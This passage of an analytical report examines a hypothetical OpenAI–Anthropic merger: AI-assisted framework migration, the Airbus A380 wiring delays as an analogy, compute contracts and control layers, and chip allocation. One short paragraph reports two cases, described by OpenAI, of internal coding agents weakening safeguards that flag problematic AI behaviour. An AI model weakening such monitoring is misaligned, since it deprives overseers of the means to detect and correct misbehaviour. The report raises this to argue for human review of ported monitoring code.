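Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of the study. Many of the migrated models were not yet in service, so the study did not count subtle errors that might appear later. The test models were a small fraction of those Google has to move, and outside YouTube the team had checked only a few from Search. Some old models also rely on quirks of TensorFlow, which can make the new version train unstably or run slowly. The agents do not yet diagnose these problems, so engineers have to do this work, which the paper calls a "debugging tax".

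### When would moving everyone pay off?

The speed of a migration strongly affects how soon a merged lab benefits from it. Suppose the lab has 1,000 engineers, and running two stacks wastes 15% of their effort, or 150 engineer-months every month. Moving 500 people to the other stack reduces their output by 40% for nine months, which loses 500 × 0.4 × 9 = 1,800 engineer-months. The waste from running two stacks continues until the migration ends, and the lab then needs 1,800 ÷ 150 = 12 months to make up the lost work. It therefore breaks even about 21 months after the migration starts.

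If AI made the whole migration 6.4 times as fast, it would take 1.4 months and 281 engineer-months of work. The lab would recover those engineer-months in another 1.9 months, about 3.3 months after starting.

That assumes AI speeds up everything, including test runs and the time people need to get used to new tools. If AI sped up only half the work, the migration would still take 5.2 months. Keeping both stacks would also take less work with AI, because agents could translate each new idea from one to the other. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

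| Assumption | Length of migration | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 9 months | 21 months |
| AI makes all the work 6.4 times as fast | 1.4 months | 3.3 months |
| AI makes half the work 6.4 times as fast | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| The same, and AI cuts the waste from two stacks to 5% | 5.2 months | 26 months |

In the last case, AI lengthens the time before migration saves more work than it took. Better agents therefore favour a single stack only if they are better at the one-off move, with all its testing and retraining, than at the daily translation between two stacks.

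The example also leaves out the cost of lost computing power. If the chosen stack ran 5% slower than the old one on 100,000 accelerators, the lab would lose the equivalent of 5,000 of them, which could easily cost more than the engineers' time.

### How much of the porting can AI do?

Google's speedup may not carry over to frontier training code. Google was changing frameworks inside one company, with one code repository, existing JAX libraries and two finished examples. Two merged labs would have none of these at first. They might also have to change chips, which would require new kernels and a new plan for splitting the model across them. Nikolov and colleagues measured how complete the code was and how much human time it took, but not whether it used thousands of chips efficiently. A mistake in a frontier model could waste weeks on 20,000 accelerators, compared with perhaps a few training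 runs for a YouTube model.

However, the agents in the study used Gemini 3 Pro, and Google has since released Gemini 4. A newer model might do considerably better on the large YouTube models.

Research on AI-written kernels is more relevant to changing chips. A common test is KernelBench, which *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes as 250 PyTorch workloads, from single operations to whole models. The AI has to write a faster version of working PyTorch code, and its score is the share of its answers that are both correct and faster than the original by a set factor. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports significant speedups from a team of agents that read measurements of the chip's performance, then write and debug CUDA code.

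However, beating ordinary PyTorch is easier than matching a frontier lab's hand-tuned kernels, and compilers can often do it too. *AutoKernel* (2026) cites an average 1.41-fold training speedup from PyTorch's own compiler across more than 180 models. Most of the AI systems that *AutoKernel* compares write CUDA or Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels, so their results are weaker evidence about moving GPU code to TPUs or Trainium.

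*How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol improved OpenAI's production kernels by itself, and that the changes cut the total cost of serving models by 20%. OpenAI's team attributes this partly to the model's training on Triton and Gluon, two GPU languages that OpenAI maintains. An agent might do worse with another lab's private tools, at least until somebody trained it on them or wrote a good playbook.

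OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more mixed results. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. That 25% success rate is compatible with the 20% saving, because an agent tuning a kernel can try many versions, time each one and keep the best. Most of its attempts can fail without harm, whereas every part of a port has to work. The 25% also excludes tasks that an agent nearly finished and a person then completed, which could still save a lot of time.

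Anthropic's figures are more impressive but less relevant to porting. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, The Decoder commented that the real productivity gain was unclear. The figures do show that Anthropic trusts AI with most of its coding. They also mean that its codebase may be growing quickly, which would leave a merged lab with more code to port.

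Agents that rewrite a training stack would also have access to its safety monitoring. EconoTimes notes that in October OpenAI reported two cases of internal coding agents weakening safeguards that flag problematic AI behaviour. A merged lab would need people to closely review the monitoring code that agents port, even if the agents' other code passed its tests.

Agents are improving fast enough that a merged lab might gain by waiting to choose a stack. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. The lab could let each team finish its current model on its own stack and start by sharing the tools that hardly depend on the chips. It could then choose a stack for the next model once it knew which chips that model would run on. The wait should have a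 deadline, because every model the teams start separately adds more code to port or maintain.

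## What went wrong when Airbus's sites designed the A380 in different software?

The Airbus A380, a double-deck airliner, entered service in October 2007, about 18 months late because the wiring in its fuselage did not fit. Airbus's German and French sites had designed parts of the aircraft with different software, and changes at one site did not reliably reach the other's designs.

### Four companies under one name

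Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium. *La situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (Le Grand and Ries, 2007), a French Senate report, says that Aérospatiale of France made the cockpit and centre section, Dasa of Germany the fuselage, British Aerospace the wings and Casa of Spain the tail. Each company billed the consortium for its parts, and workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft. In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish companies merged to form EADS, which owned 80% of Airbus, and Airbus became a single company. The sites changed little, and the countries kept negotiating over how to divide the work.

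The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2006) records Louis Gallois, who had just taken over Airbus, telling French deputies that the merger existed in law but not in the factories. He said the old national chains of command had survived alongside the official one, and each country had a fixed share of production, with 35% each for France and Germany, 20% for Britain and 10% for Spain.

The A380 was the first aircraft the merged company developed from start to finish. The Hamburg plant built the front and rear fuselage, including the wiring, while the Saint-Nazaire plant built the nose and centre. The wings came from Wales and the tail from Spain. Workers in Toulouse assembled the sections, and the aircraft then flew to Hamburg to have its cabin fitted and be painted.

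### How the wires came to be too short

Christian Streiff, Airbus's chief executive from July to October 2006, told staff in a leaked speech that each A380 had 530 kilometres of cable, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors (FlightGlobal, 2006). He said the wiring was twice as complex as that of the A340-600, Airbus's next largest aircraft. Engineers group the wires into bundles called harnesses, whose length and route depend on everything around them. If a bracket moves, a harness may have to be longer. If a flight test shows that a power cable is disturbing a signal cable, engineers have to move them apart.

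To keep up with such changes, the engineers needed a current three-dimensional model of the whole aircraft, called the digital mock-up. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that Noël Forgeard, who then ran Airbus, asked every site to use one design program, CATIA 5. The German engineers resisted and kept using CATIA 4. Tom Williams, Airbus's head of programmes, told the newspaper that the German engineers entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted it. A harness could therefore fit in the model but not in the aircraft.

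The mismatch grew once the prototypes began to fly. Le Grand (2006) explains in an earlier Senate report that engineers were supposed to use the mock-up to adapt the wiring after each change prompted by flight testing. The team in Hamburg could not work with it fast enough, so the harness designs fell behind the changes to the structure.

Workers discovered most of the errors only when they installed the harnesses or joined the sections. *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (Williams, AIN, 2006) describes brackets that did not fit and walls where the model showed open space. A cable laid from the front of the aircraft to the back could end half a metre short. Kingsley-Jones, who inspected one of the aircraft for Flight International in July 2006, reports that the sites had been sending unfinished sections to Toulouse since 2005 to avoid slowing the line. This made the problem harder to contain,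 because unfinished work from several factories piled up in one hall.

Mechanics could not lengthen a short harness by splicing in more wire, because every extra connection adds electrical resistance. They had to replace the whole harness, often behind air-conditioning ducts, and record the change. Andreas Fehring, who managed the recovery work in Toulouse, gave Kingsley-Jones the example of a fairly simple change that took 100 hours. Airbus had to make it on three test aircraft and ten others already assembled, for a total of 1,300 hours.

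A leaked diplomatic cable, US Embassy Paris' *Airbus -- Forging a Corporation From a Consortium* (2008), adds that Airbus sent 1,300 German mechanics to Toulouse because French workers could not take over Germany's part of the aircraft. Meanwhile, workers on the A380 line in Hamburg had so little to do that managers sent dozens of them each day to mop floors that were already clean.

### The delays and the bill

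Airbus revised its A380 delivery schedule three times in 16 months. These figures come from the French civil aviation authority, as printed in Le Grand and Ries. The last column is their sum.

| Schedule | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Total by end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 109 |
| June 2005 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 45 | 115 |
| June 2006 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 43 | 83 |
| October 2006 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 39 |

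News reports give slightly different numbers for June 2006. China Daily's *EADS says A380 jet to be delayed a year* (2006), for instance, lists nine deliveries in 2007 instead of 13. The June 2005 row is the strangest, because Airbus had just admitted a delay yet planned to have delivered more aircraft by the end of 2009 than originally scheduled.

EADS shares fell 26% after the second announcement. Streiff then ordered a full review, which found that in June the company had not understood how serious the problem was. Even the October schedule proved too optimistic, and Airbus told customers of further changes because building the first aircraft by hand was taking longer than planned (Airbus, 2008).

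In October 2006, EADS expected the A380 delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs* (Harrison, 2006) splits this into €2 billion from the earlier estimate and €2.8 billion of new costs. Gallois put the effect on cash at €6.3 billion. He expected to recover some of the profit after 2010, but not the penalties or the lost customers. These forecasts exclude the A380's later commercial failure, which Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End* attributes to a misreading of the market.

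### Which causes have good evidence?

The mismatch between design tools is the best-supported explanation. Streiff called it the root cause after his review, and as a newcomer from another industry he had little reason to invent a flaw in decisions made before he arrived. The details are less certain. Fortune's *How the wiring unraveled* says that Hamburg at first drew in two dimensions and Toulouse in three, and other newspapers report much the same about CATIA 4 and CATIA 5. But Streiff's speech lists CATIA 4 among the proven tools that Airbus was about to install at all the A380 sites, which would be an odd choice if the older version had been the problem. The trouble probably lay more in the mixture of tools, and in how the wiring software exchanged data with the mock-up, than in one outdated program.

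Inexperience also mattered. Airbus said publicly that the mock-up had arrived late and that its users were still learning, according to domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), which closely reproduces the company's statement. Le Grand found that the Hamburg team lacked the experience their French colleagues had gained on the A340-600, and blamed management for not planning for this. Forgeard told the Senate that Hamburg had failed to check its drawings against the overall design, but he was defending his own record. If Le Grand is right, giving Hamburg the newest software earlier would not have helped unless Airbus had also trained people to use it.

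The A380 went through many late changes, which Fehring gave as the main cause in July 2006. He also said that Airbus had left itself no margin for surprises by increasing production while it was still developing the aircraft. However, new aircraft always change during testing, and the mock-up was there to deal with that, so the late changes explain why the tools were under so much strain but not why they failed.

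Some of the changes came from the airlines. Each aircraft had about 500 seats with individual screens, and customers wanted different entertainment systems. Airbus had made them settle their cabin designs early, but some later changed their minds. Airbus would not say how much of the rewiring was due to cabin designs and how much to flight tests.

The evidence on aluminium is limited. Williams told reporters that bends shorten aluminium wires more than copper ones and that the models did not allow for this, but he did not say how many harnesses it affected. If he was right, the same error could have happened even if every engineer had used the same program.

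There is good evidence that managers were slow to report bad news. Streiff spoke of a "green culture" in which the truth did not come out. Gallois told the deputies that managers rarely advertise a delay, that they promise to make it up, and that it is hard to tell when they stop believing the promise. The evidence for a deliberate cover-up is much weaker. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding the problem to save jobs, but his own members' jobs were also at stake. In 2009 a report by France's market regulator alleged that Forgeard and six others had sold shares while knowing about the delay, according to DW's *Insider trading* (2009). The regulator later cleared all 17 people it had investigated, and The National's *EADS cleared after inquiry* reports that the regulator found no evidence that they had known about the delay.

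Gallois saw the unfinished merger as the deeper cause of the problems. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same divided company delivered a record 434 aircraft in 2006. In the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*, aviation consultant Hans Weber thought Airbus had got away with its old habits on earlier aircraft because they were less demanding.

### The repair

Streiff seriously considered stopping the line. John Leahy, Airbus's head of sales, argued that restarting might take two years and that many orders would be gone by then. Airbus decided to finish roughly the first 25 aircraft by hand with the existing tools. Meanwhile, its engineers would install common tools, redo the harness design and complete the mock-up in time for the 26th aircraft.

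Streiff had ordered the common tools in July 2006. Schwartz (2007), in *Big plane, big problems*, reported that they would not be ready until the end of 2008, about two and a half years later, even though the change was urgent. Until then Toulouse ran at a quarter of its intended rate, since there was no point in joining sections faster than Hamburg could rewire them.

Airbus also sent specialists from Wales and Saint-Nazaire to help in Hamburg and Toulouse, and trained staff on the new tools. One manager took charge of all A380 work in Hamburg, with a team from across the company that sat together and reviewed progress twice a day. Streiff resigned days after announcing the plan, about three months into the job. Gallois kept the plan and did not change each country's share of production. He ran Airbus while remaining co-chief executive of EADS, which removed a layer of management that had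 caused conflict.

For its next airliner, the A350, Airbus put everyone on one design platform. Dassault Systèmes, which makes CATIA and so is not a neutral source, says up to 4,000 people used the platform each day, 85% of them from suppliers. It also quotes an Airbus manager who recalled that each site had kept its own mock-up on earlier programmes. Dörfler and Baumann (2014) studied the recovery in *Learning from a Drastic Failure* and concluded that even imperfect emergency measures can prepare a company for more systematic change. The hand-wiring fits that description because it kept production going while engineers replaced the tools.

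### How far does the comparison with AI labs hold?

A merged lab would come closest to repeating the A380's problem if it built one model from parts made in different training stacks. For example, if one former lab prepares the data with an updated tokenizer and the other trains the model with the old version, the same number can stand for two different pieces of text. The training software would probably accept the data anyway, and the model would learn less from it. This kind of mistake is realistic, because TensorFlow and Flax have different default settings, and those differences also raise no error message.

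If each lab kept its own complete stack and trained separate models, such a mismatch could arise in far fewer places. Airbus did not have that option, because every A380 needed sections from all four countries. Its experience is therefore a strong argument against splitting one model between incompatible stacks, but a weaker argument against owning two complete stacks.

Airbus's troubles also took years to appear. EADS was formed in 2000, and the wiring problems became serious between 2004 and 2006, while sales of older aircraft were booming. A merged lab might similarly keep serving its existing models without difficulty and conclude that integration could wait. It would find out whether that was true when its teams first designed a model together. By then, someone would need the authority to decide which tools everyone used, an authority Forgeard either lacked or did not exercise.

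Airbus had to make each correction on every A380 it had already assembled, whereas engineers at an AI lab can fix a shared program once and copy it to every machine. They can also combine the parts early, for example by running the whole process on a small model every night. Airbus tested the aircraft's systems extensively on the ground but, as FlightGlobal pointed out, it had apparently overlooked the production process.

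Software engineers can also go back to an earlier version, but that helps a training run only if they know when the error began. In the invented run from earlier, 20,000 accelerators work for 52 days. If a bug enters on day 20 and someone notices on day 24, the lab returns to an earlier checkpoint and loses about four days. If a setting was wrong from the first step, the lab has no good checkpoint to return to. If nobody notices until the end, the lab may have wasted 25 million accelerator-hours, and it would need another 52 days to repeat the run after finding the cause.

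## Who controls the computing power a merged lab would inherit?

Most of a merged lab's chips would belong to other companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Their providers include Google, which owns DeepMind, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. The merged lab would mainly inherit contracts, whose terms would limit what it could do with the machines.

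### Five layers of control

Control over a data centre has five layers, and a different company may hold each one.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | How they could cut off the lab | How they could reassign capacity | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Site owner, electricity supplier, regulators | Stop power to the whole site | Sell the power to someone else, usually over years | Total power use |
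| Building | Data-centre operator | Turn off the cooling or lock the doors | Let the space to a new tenant when the lease ends | The equipment, and who visits it |
| Chips | Cloud company, leasing company or lender | Take the chips back if the lab stops paying | Lease them to another customer | Little, unless they also run the machines |
| Cloud software | Cloud company | Disable the lab's account within minutes | Give the machines to another customer | Which machines are busy, and how much data moves between them |
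| Jobs | The lab | Stop its own jobs | Switch chips from one model to another | Everything |

The table shows what each party is physically able to do, which is often more than its contract allows. A cloud company would normally break its contract if it locked out a customer who had paid its bills and followed the rules. A failure further down the supply chain can stop the lab's work even if its cloud company wants to keep serving it. In July 2026, for example, 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported on a lawsuit seeking to shut down the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, because SpaceX allegedly lacked the permits to run them. Anthropic rents capacity there but could have done little about the turbines.

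Google controls nearly all the layers in its own data centres, while control of Anthropic's computing power is more divided. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes two leasing arrangements. In one, TeraWulf is leasing out about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years. In the other, a separate financing company bought Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Its lenders would probably want to know who was taking over the payments before they agreed to transfer the lease.

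Some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. A merged lab could therefore replace the chips at a site several times while still paying for the site, and could switch to a different type of chip each time.

The cloud layer is the most sensitive for a merger of rivals. A cloud company can learn useful things about a customer without reading its code. If 50,000 chips that had been handling scattered requests suddenly started exchanging data every few seconds, its engineers could guess that a large training run had begun. Reading the weights would be a far more serious breach, and encryption can make it harder. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

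Anthropic has the most freedom at the top layer. There, software that it spent years building assigns jobs to chips across its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The description is accurate for scheduling, but each part of the pool still has its own owner and contract.

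### Where the three labs get their compute

Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. By 2 November 2026 it had signed for about $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026, about half is due after 2030, and much of the capacity does not exist yet.

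These are the four largest cloud agreements with published terms:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
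| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic has also agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom. It expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031, depending on prices and how the suppliers deploy the chips.

Some of the computing power covered by these commitments may never be delivered. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or covers contracts that one side can end. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic's prospectus also doesn't name every supplier. *Adding it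 Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Akamai, another cloud company, had disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus doesn't list under Akamai's name.

Both companies have confirmed that Anthropic uses SpaceX's cluster in Memphis. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is eleven times as many chips as the hypothetical training run described earlier needs. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, including capacity at Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). Further deals between the two companies should bring the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December 2026.

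SpaceX had capacity to rent out at Colossus 1 partly because it had trouble using the site itself. Network delays and mismatched chips kept it from connecting the site to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had this trouble even though it controlled both ends of the connection, so a merged lab could expect similar problems connecting sites with different owners.

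OpenAI has made no comparable filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle for the Stargate data centres and $250 billion with Microsoft. It lists $248 billion for Amazon's contracts with the two labs, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI total uses face values and includes upper limits, so OpenAI may not have to pay all of it. It is also hard to compare with Anthropic's own figures, because AIStockWire's total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, more than $200 billion below the total in Anthropic's filing.

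Google supplies DeepMind from its own data centres but does not publish how many chips the lab receives. Google also rents extra capacity. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX, which also rents capacity to Anthropic, about $920 million a month under a deal that runs until June 2029.

DeepMind would be the hardest of the three to bring into a merger with its compute intact. It has no supply contracts for a successor to take over, so if it left Google, it would have only the chips Google agreed to sell or lease to it.

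### Which contract terms decide whether capacity follows a merger?

An assignment clause governs whether a company may transfer its contract to another company. A change-of-control clause applies when the customer stays the same but gets a new owner, and it may let the supplier end the contract or ask for new terms. If OpenAI and Anthropic became subsidiaries of a new parent company, each could keep the contracts it had signed, so an assignment clause might not apply, but a change-of-control clause still could.

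Outsiders don't know whether the most important contracts contain such clauses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but not the cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including chip prices. SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, reports that SpaceX based its case for leaving them out on the 90-day exit, although Anthropic later disclosed that neither side could give notice before January 2027.

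The suppliers' shares in Anthropic would give them little influence over a merger. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mostly hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one. If Google or Amazon wanted to stop or shape a merger, its supply contracts would probably give it more leverage than its shares.

Minimum spending commitments would limit a merged lab even if every contract survived. Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Under the Google and Amazon agreements, it must pay any shortfall, with some exceptions. For example, if the merged lab had spent only $90 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe up to $31.3 billion for capacity it had not used.

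Anthropic's minimum spending commitments affect the choice of training stack. A merged lab that moved everyone to OpenAI's Nvidia-based software would still owe Google and Amazon a combined average of about $27.5 billion a year. Both companies also rent out Nvidia GPUs, which might count towards the minimums, but Anthropic has not disclosed which services qualify.

Some of the money is also tied to particular hardware. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment, so Anthropic cannot spend that financing on GPUs elsewhere. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity under their commercial agreements. If a merged lab slowed its expansion at Amazon to use more of OpenAI's capacity at Oracle, it might have to wait longer for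 that money.

The two labs' published termination terms differ greatly. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. They may be just as strict, so a merger planner can't assume they would be easier to cancel.

Either side can end the SpaceX agreements, which is risky for a tenant. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could end the deal and offer it again at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose revenue if computing power became cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Palihapitiya's prediction depends on newly elected governors slowing data centre construction, which may not happen. But Musk's reply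 does not help a tenant that needs the chips, because SpaceX can wait for a better price more easily than a lab can stop serving its customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which may now be too low if it was based on the original price of $1.25 billion a month.

Suppliers' exclusive rights seem less of an obstacle than they once were. Both labs buy from several competing clouds, so no supplier can have an exclusive right to all their work, though one might still have exclusive rights to something narrower, such as selling a certain model.

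Limits on use may matter more. Cloud contracts often specify who may use the service, whether the customer may resell it and where the data may go. After a merger, OpenAI's staff could normally run jobs on Anthropic's capacity if the contract let Anthropic's "affiliates" use it, but not if it covered Anthropic alone. Neither lab has published these terms for its large cloud contracts.

### What could a merged OpenAI and Anthropic redirect?

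Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merge on 1 January 2027. They become subsidiaries of a new parent and keep their contracts, and no supplier leaves because of the merger. The merged lab decides to cancel Anthropic's next pretraining run, which would have used 50,000 of Google's TPUs. It wants to give that computing power to OpenAI's models, whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs.

Porting OpenAI's code to TPUs could take months, but the lab could try a swap within a week. Anthropic already serves Claude on both TPUs and GPUs, so it could move some of Claude's requests from SpaceX's GPUs to the TPUs that the cancelled run would have used. If each TPU handled as many requests as 0.8 of a GPU, the swap would free 40,000 GPUs without anyone porting a model. Google would receive the same payments, and the swap would not require its permission unless the contract limited what the TPUs could be used for.

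The lab could use the freed GPUs for Claude at once. Using them for OpenAI's models would require a SpaceX contract that allows it, as well as new accounts and security checks. SpaceX might also object, since Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, and SpaceX's Grok competes with both labs' models. If he did not want OpenAI's software on his chips, SpaceX could give notice to end the contract as soon as the initial periods were over. It might be wiser to keep SpaceX's machines for Claude and look for GPUs to free at Microsoft, which already supplies both companies.

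OpenAI could switch its own machines at Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon between training and inference within the same week, provided they had the right network and enough memory for the new job. These changes stay within one company's account, so they are the least likely to need a supplier's help.

Within a year, the merged lab could finish porting some models and run them on chips that only one of the two labs had used before. It could also choose different chips for buildings that are still empty. Under its "Anthropic Direct" programme, Anthropic secures space and power early but waits to commit to chips until it knows what it needs. The merged lab could also cancel blocks of Microsoft capacity not yet delivered, though that would free up money rather than chips.

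The merged lab could free the most money by ending its two agreements with SpaceX. If it gave notice as early as possible, it could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. At full delivery, the two cost about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But leaving would be risky. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027, so much of the replacement capacity might not be ready. The merged lab would more likely keep paying SpaceX until other chips arrived, though SpaceX could still end the agreements first.

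The merged lab would have to renegotiate its contracts to reduce a minimum payment or move it to another supplier. It could not redirect money it owed Google to Microsoft, even if Microsoft had better chips for the job. The same should be assumed of OpenAI's commitments to Oracle and Microsoft until someone reads those contracts and finds a term that allows such changes.

Microsoft and Amazon would be the easiest suppliers to negotiate with, because each already has large contracts with both labs. Microsoft has about $295 billion of commitments from the two labs. It could let them share their capacity without losing revenue, and might ask for a longer contract in return. Amazon could do the same, although the merged lab would still need software that worked on Trainium to use all of Amazon's capacity.

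Google's interests would be more mixed. It owns shares in Anthropic and expects at least $121.3 billion from its cloud contract, so it would gain if the merged lab did well. But the lab would also be Google DeepMind's strongest competitor. Ending the contract without a valid reason would be expensive for Google and alarm its other cloud customers. It could more easily turn down requests for extra TPUs, or give DeepMind the newest ones first. The merged lab would probably keep the capacity Google had already promised, but it should not count on Google for the chips it needed to pull ahead of DeepMind.

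## How would a pooled fleet of different chips be shared out?

A merged lab would have several types of chip and several kinds of work, and each type of chip would suit some work better than others. For example, the lab could move Claude's requests to TPUs to free GPUs for OpenAI's models. If contracts allowed capacity to move freely, the lab could work out the best division with simple arithmetic. This arithmetic is fairly reliable for inference, but much less so for one very large training run.

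### The allocation problem

The lab has four main kinds of work: large training runs, experiments, reinforcement learning and inference. Its planners need a table of throughputs, which lists how much of each kind of work a thousand chips of each type can do. Let T(w, j) be the throughput of workload w on chip type j, n(j) the number of chips of that type in thousands, and x(w, j) the share of them that the lab gives to that workload. The planners choose the shares that maximise

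Σⱼ n(j) × T(training, j) × x(training, j)

subject to these conditions:

- Inference output, Σⱼ n(j) × T(inference, j) × x(inference, j), must at least match customers' demand. Experiments and reinforcement learning have minimums of the same form.
- The shares for each chip type add up to at most 1, and none is negative.
- T(w, j) is zero if the code for that workload does not run on that chip.

This allocation problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) describes Gavel, a scheduler built on the same idea, with a row for each job instead of each kind of work.

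Suppose a merged lab has 300,000 chips of type A and 300,000 of type B, and does only two kinds of work.

| Output per thousand chips | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 6 |
| Type B | 9 | 9 |

Customers need 2,250 units of inference. The next table compares five ways to supply them. The top row shows the labs before the merger, when one owns all the A chips, the other owns all the B chips, and each supplies half the inference.

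| Arrangement | Type A | Type B | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 112,500 train, 187,500 serve | 175,000 train, 125,000 serve | 2,700 |
| Each type split evenly | 150,000 train, 150,000 serve | 150,000 train, 150,000 serve | 2,850 |
| Specialised | All train | 50,000 train, 250,000 serve | 3,450 |
| Training code runs only on B | All serve | 250,000 train, 50,000 serve | 2,250 |
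| Training code runs only on A | All train | 250,000 serve, 50,000 spare | 3,000 |

Specialising produces 21% more training than the even split, with the same chips and the same inference. If the lab moves a thousand A chips from inference to training, it gains 10 units of training and loses 6 of inference. To replace those 6 units, it has to move 667 B chips the other way, which reduces training by only 6 units. The gain exists because the two types of chip have different ratios of training to inference output, so it would exist even if one type were better at both.

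Software that runs on only one type of chip can eliminate the gain from pooling. If the training code runs only on B, the merged lab trains less than the two labs did separately. Porting that code to A would be worth 1,200 units, while porting A's training code to B would be worth 450. On these numbers, a lab that wanted a single training stack should choose A's and port the inference code to B.

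The programme also shows how much training each extra unit of inference displaces. While some B chips are still training, it displaces one unit. Above 2,700 units of inference, all the B chips are used for inference and the lab has to use A chips, so each extra unit displaces 1.67 units of training. Managers could use these figures to decide whether a new product is worth the research it displaces.

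The planners have to measure the throughputs themselves, because makers' specifications can be badly misleading. *MemX* (2026) describes two GPUs from different vendors with peak speeds that differ by a factor of only 1.17, but in training one was about 1.9 times as fast as the other because its software was more mature and its kernels more efficient. A merged lab's throughput table would also change each time its engineers tuned a kernel.

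### Why a large run is harder to spread out

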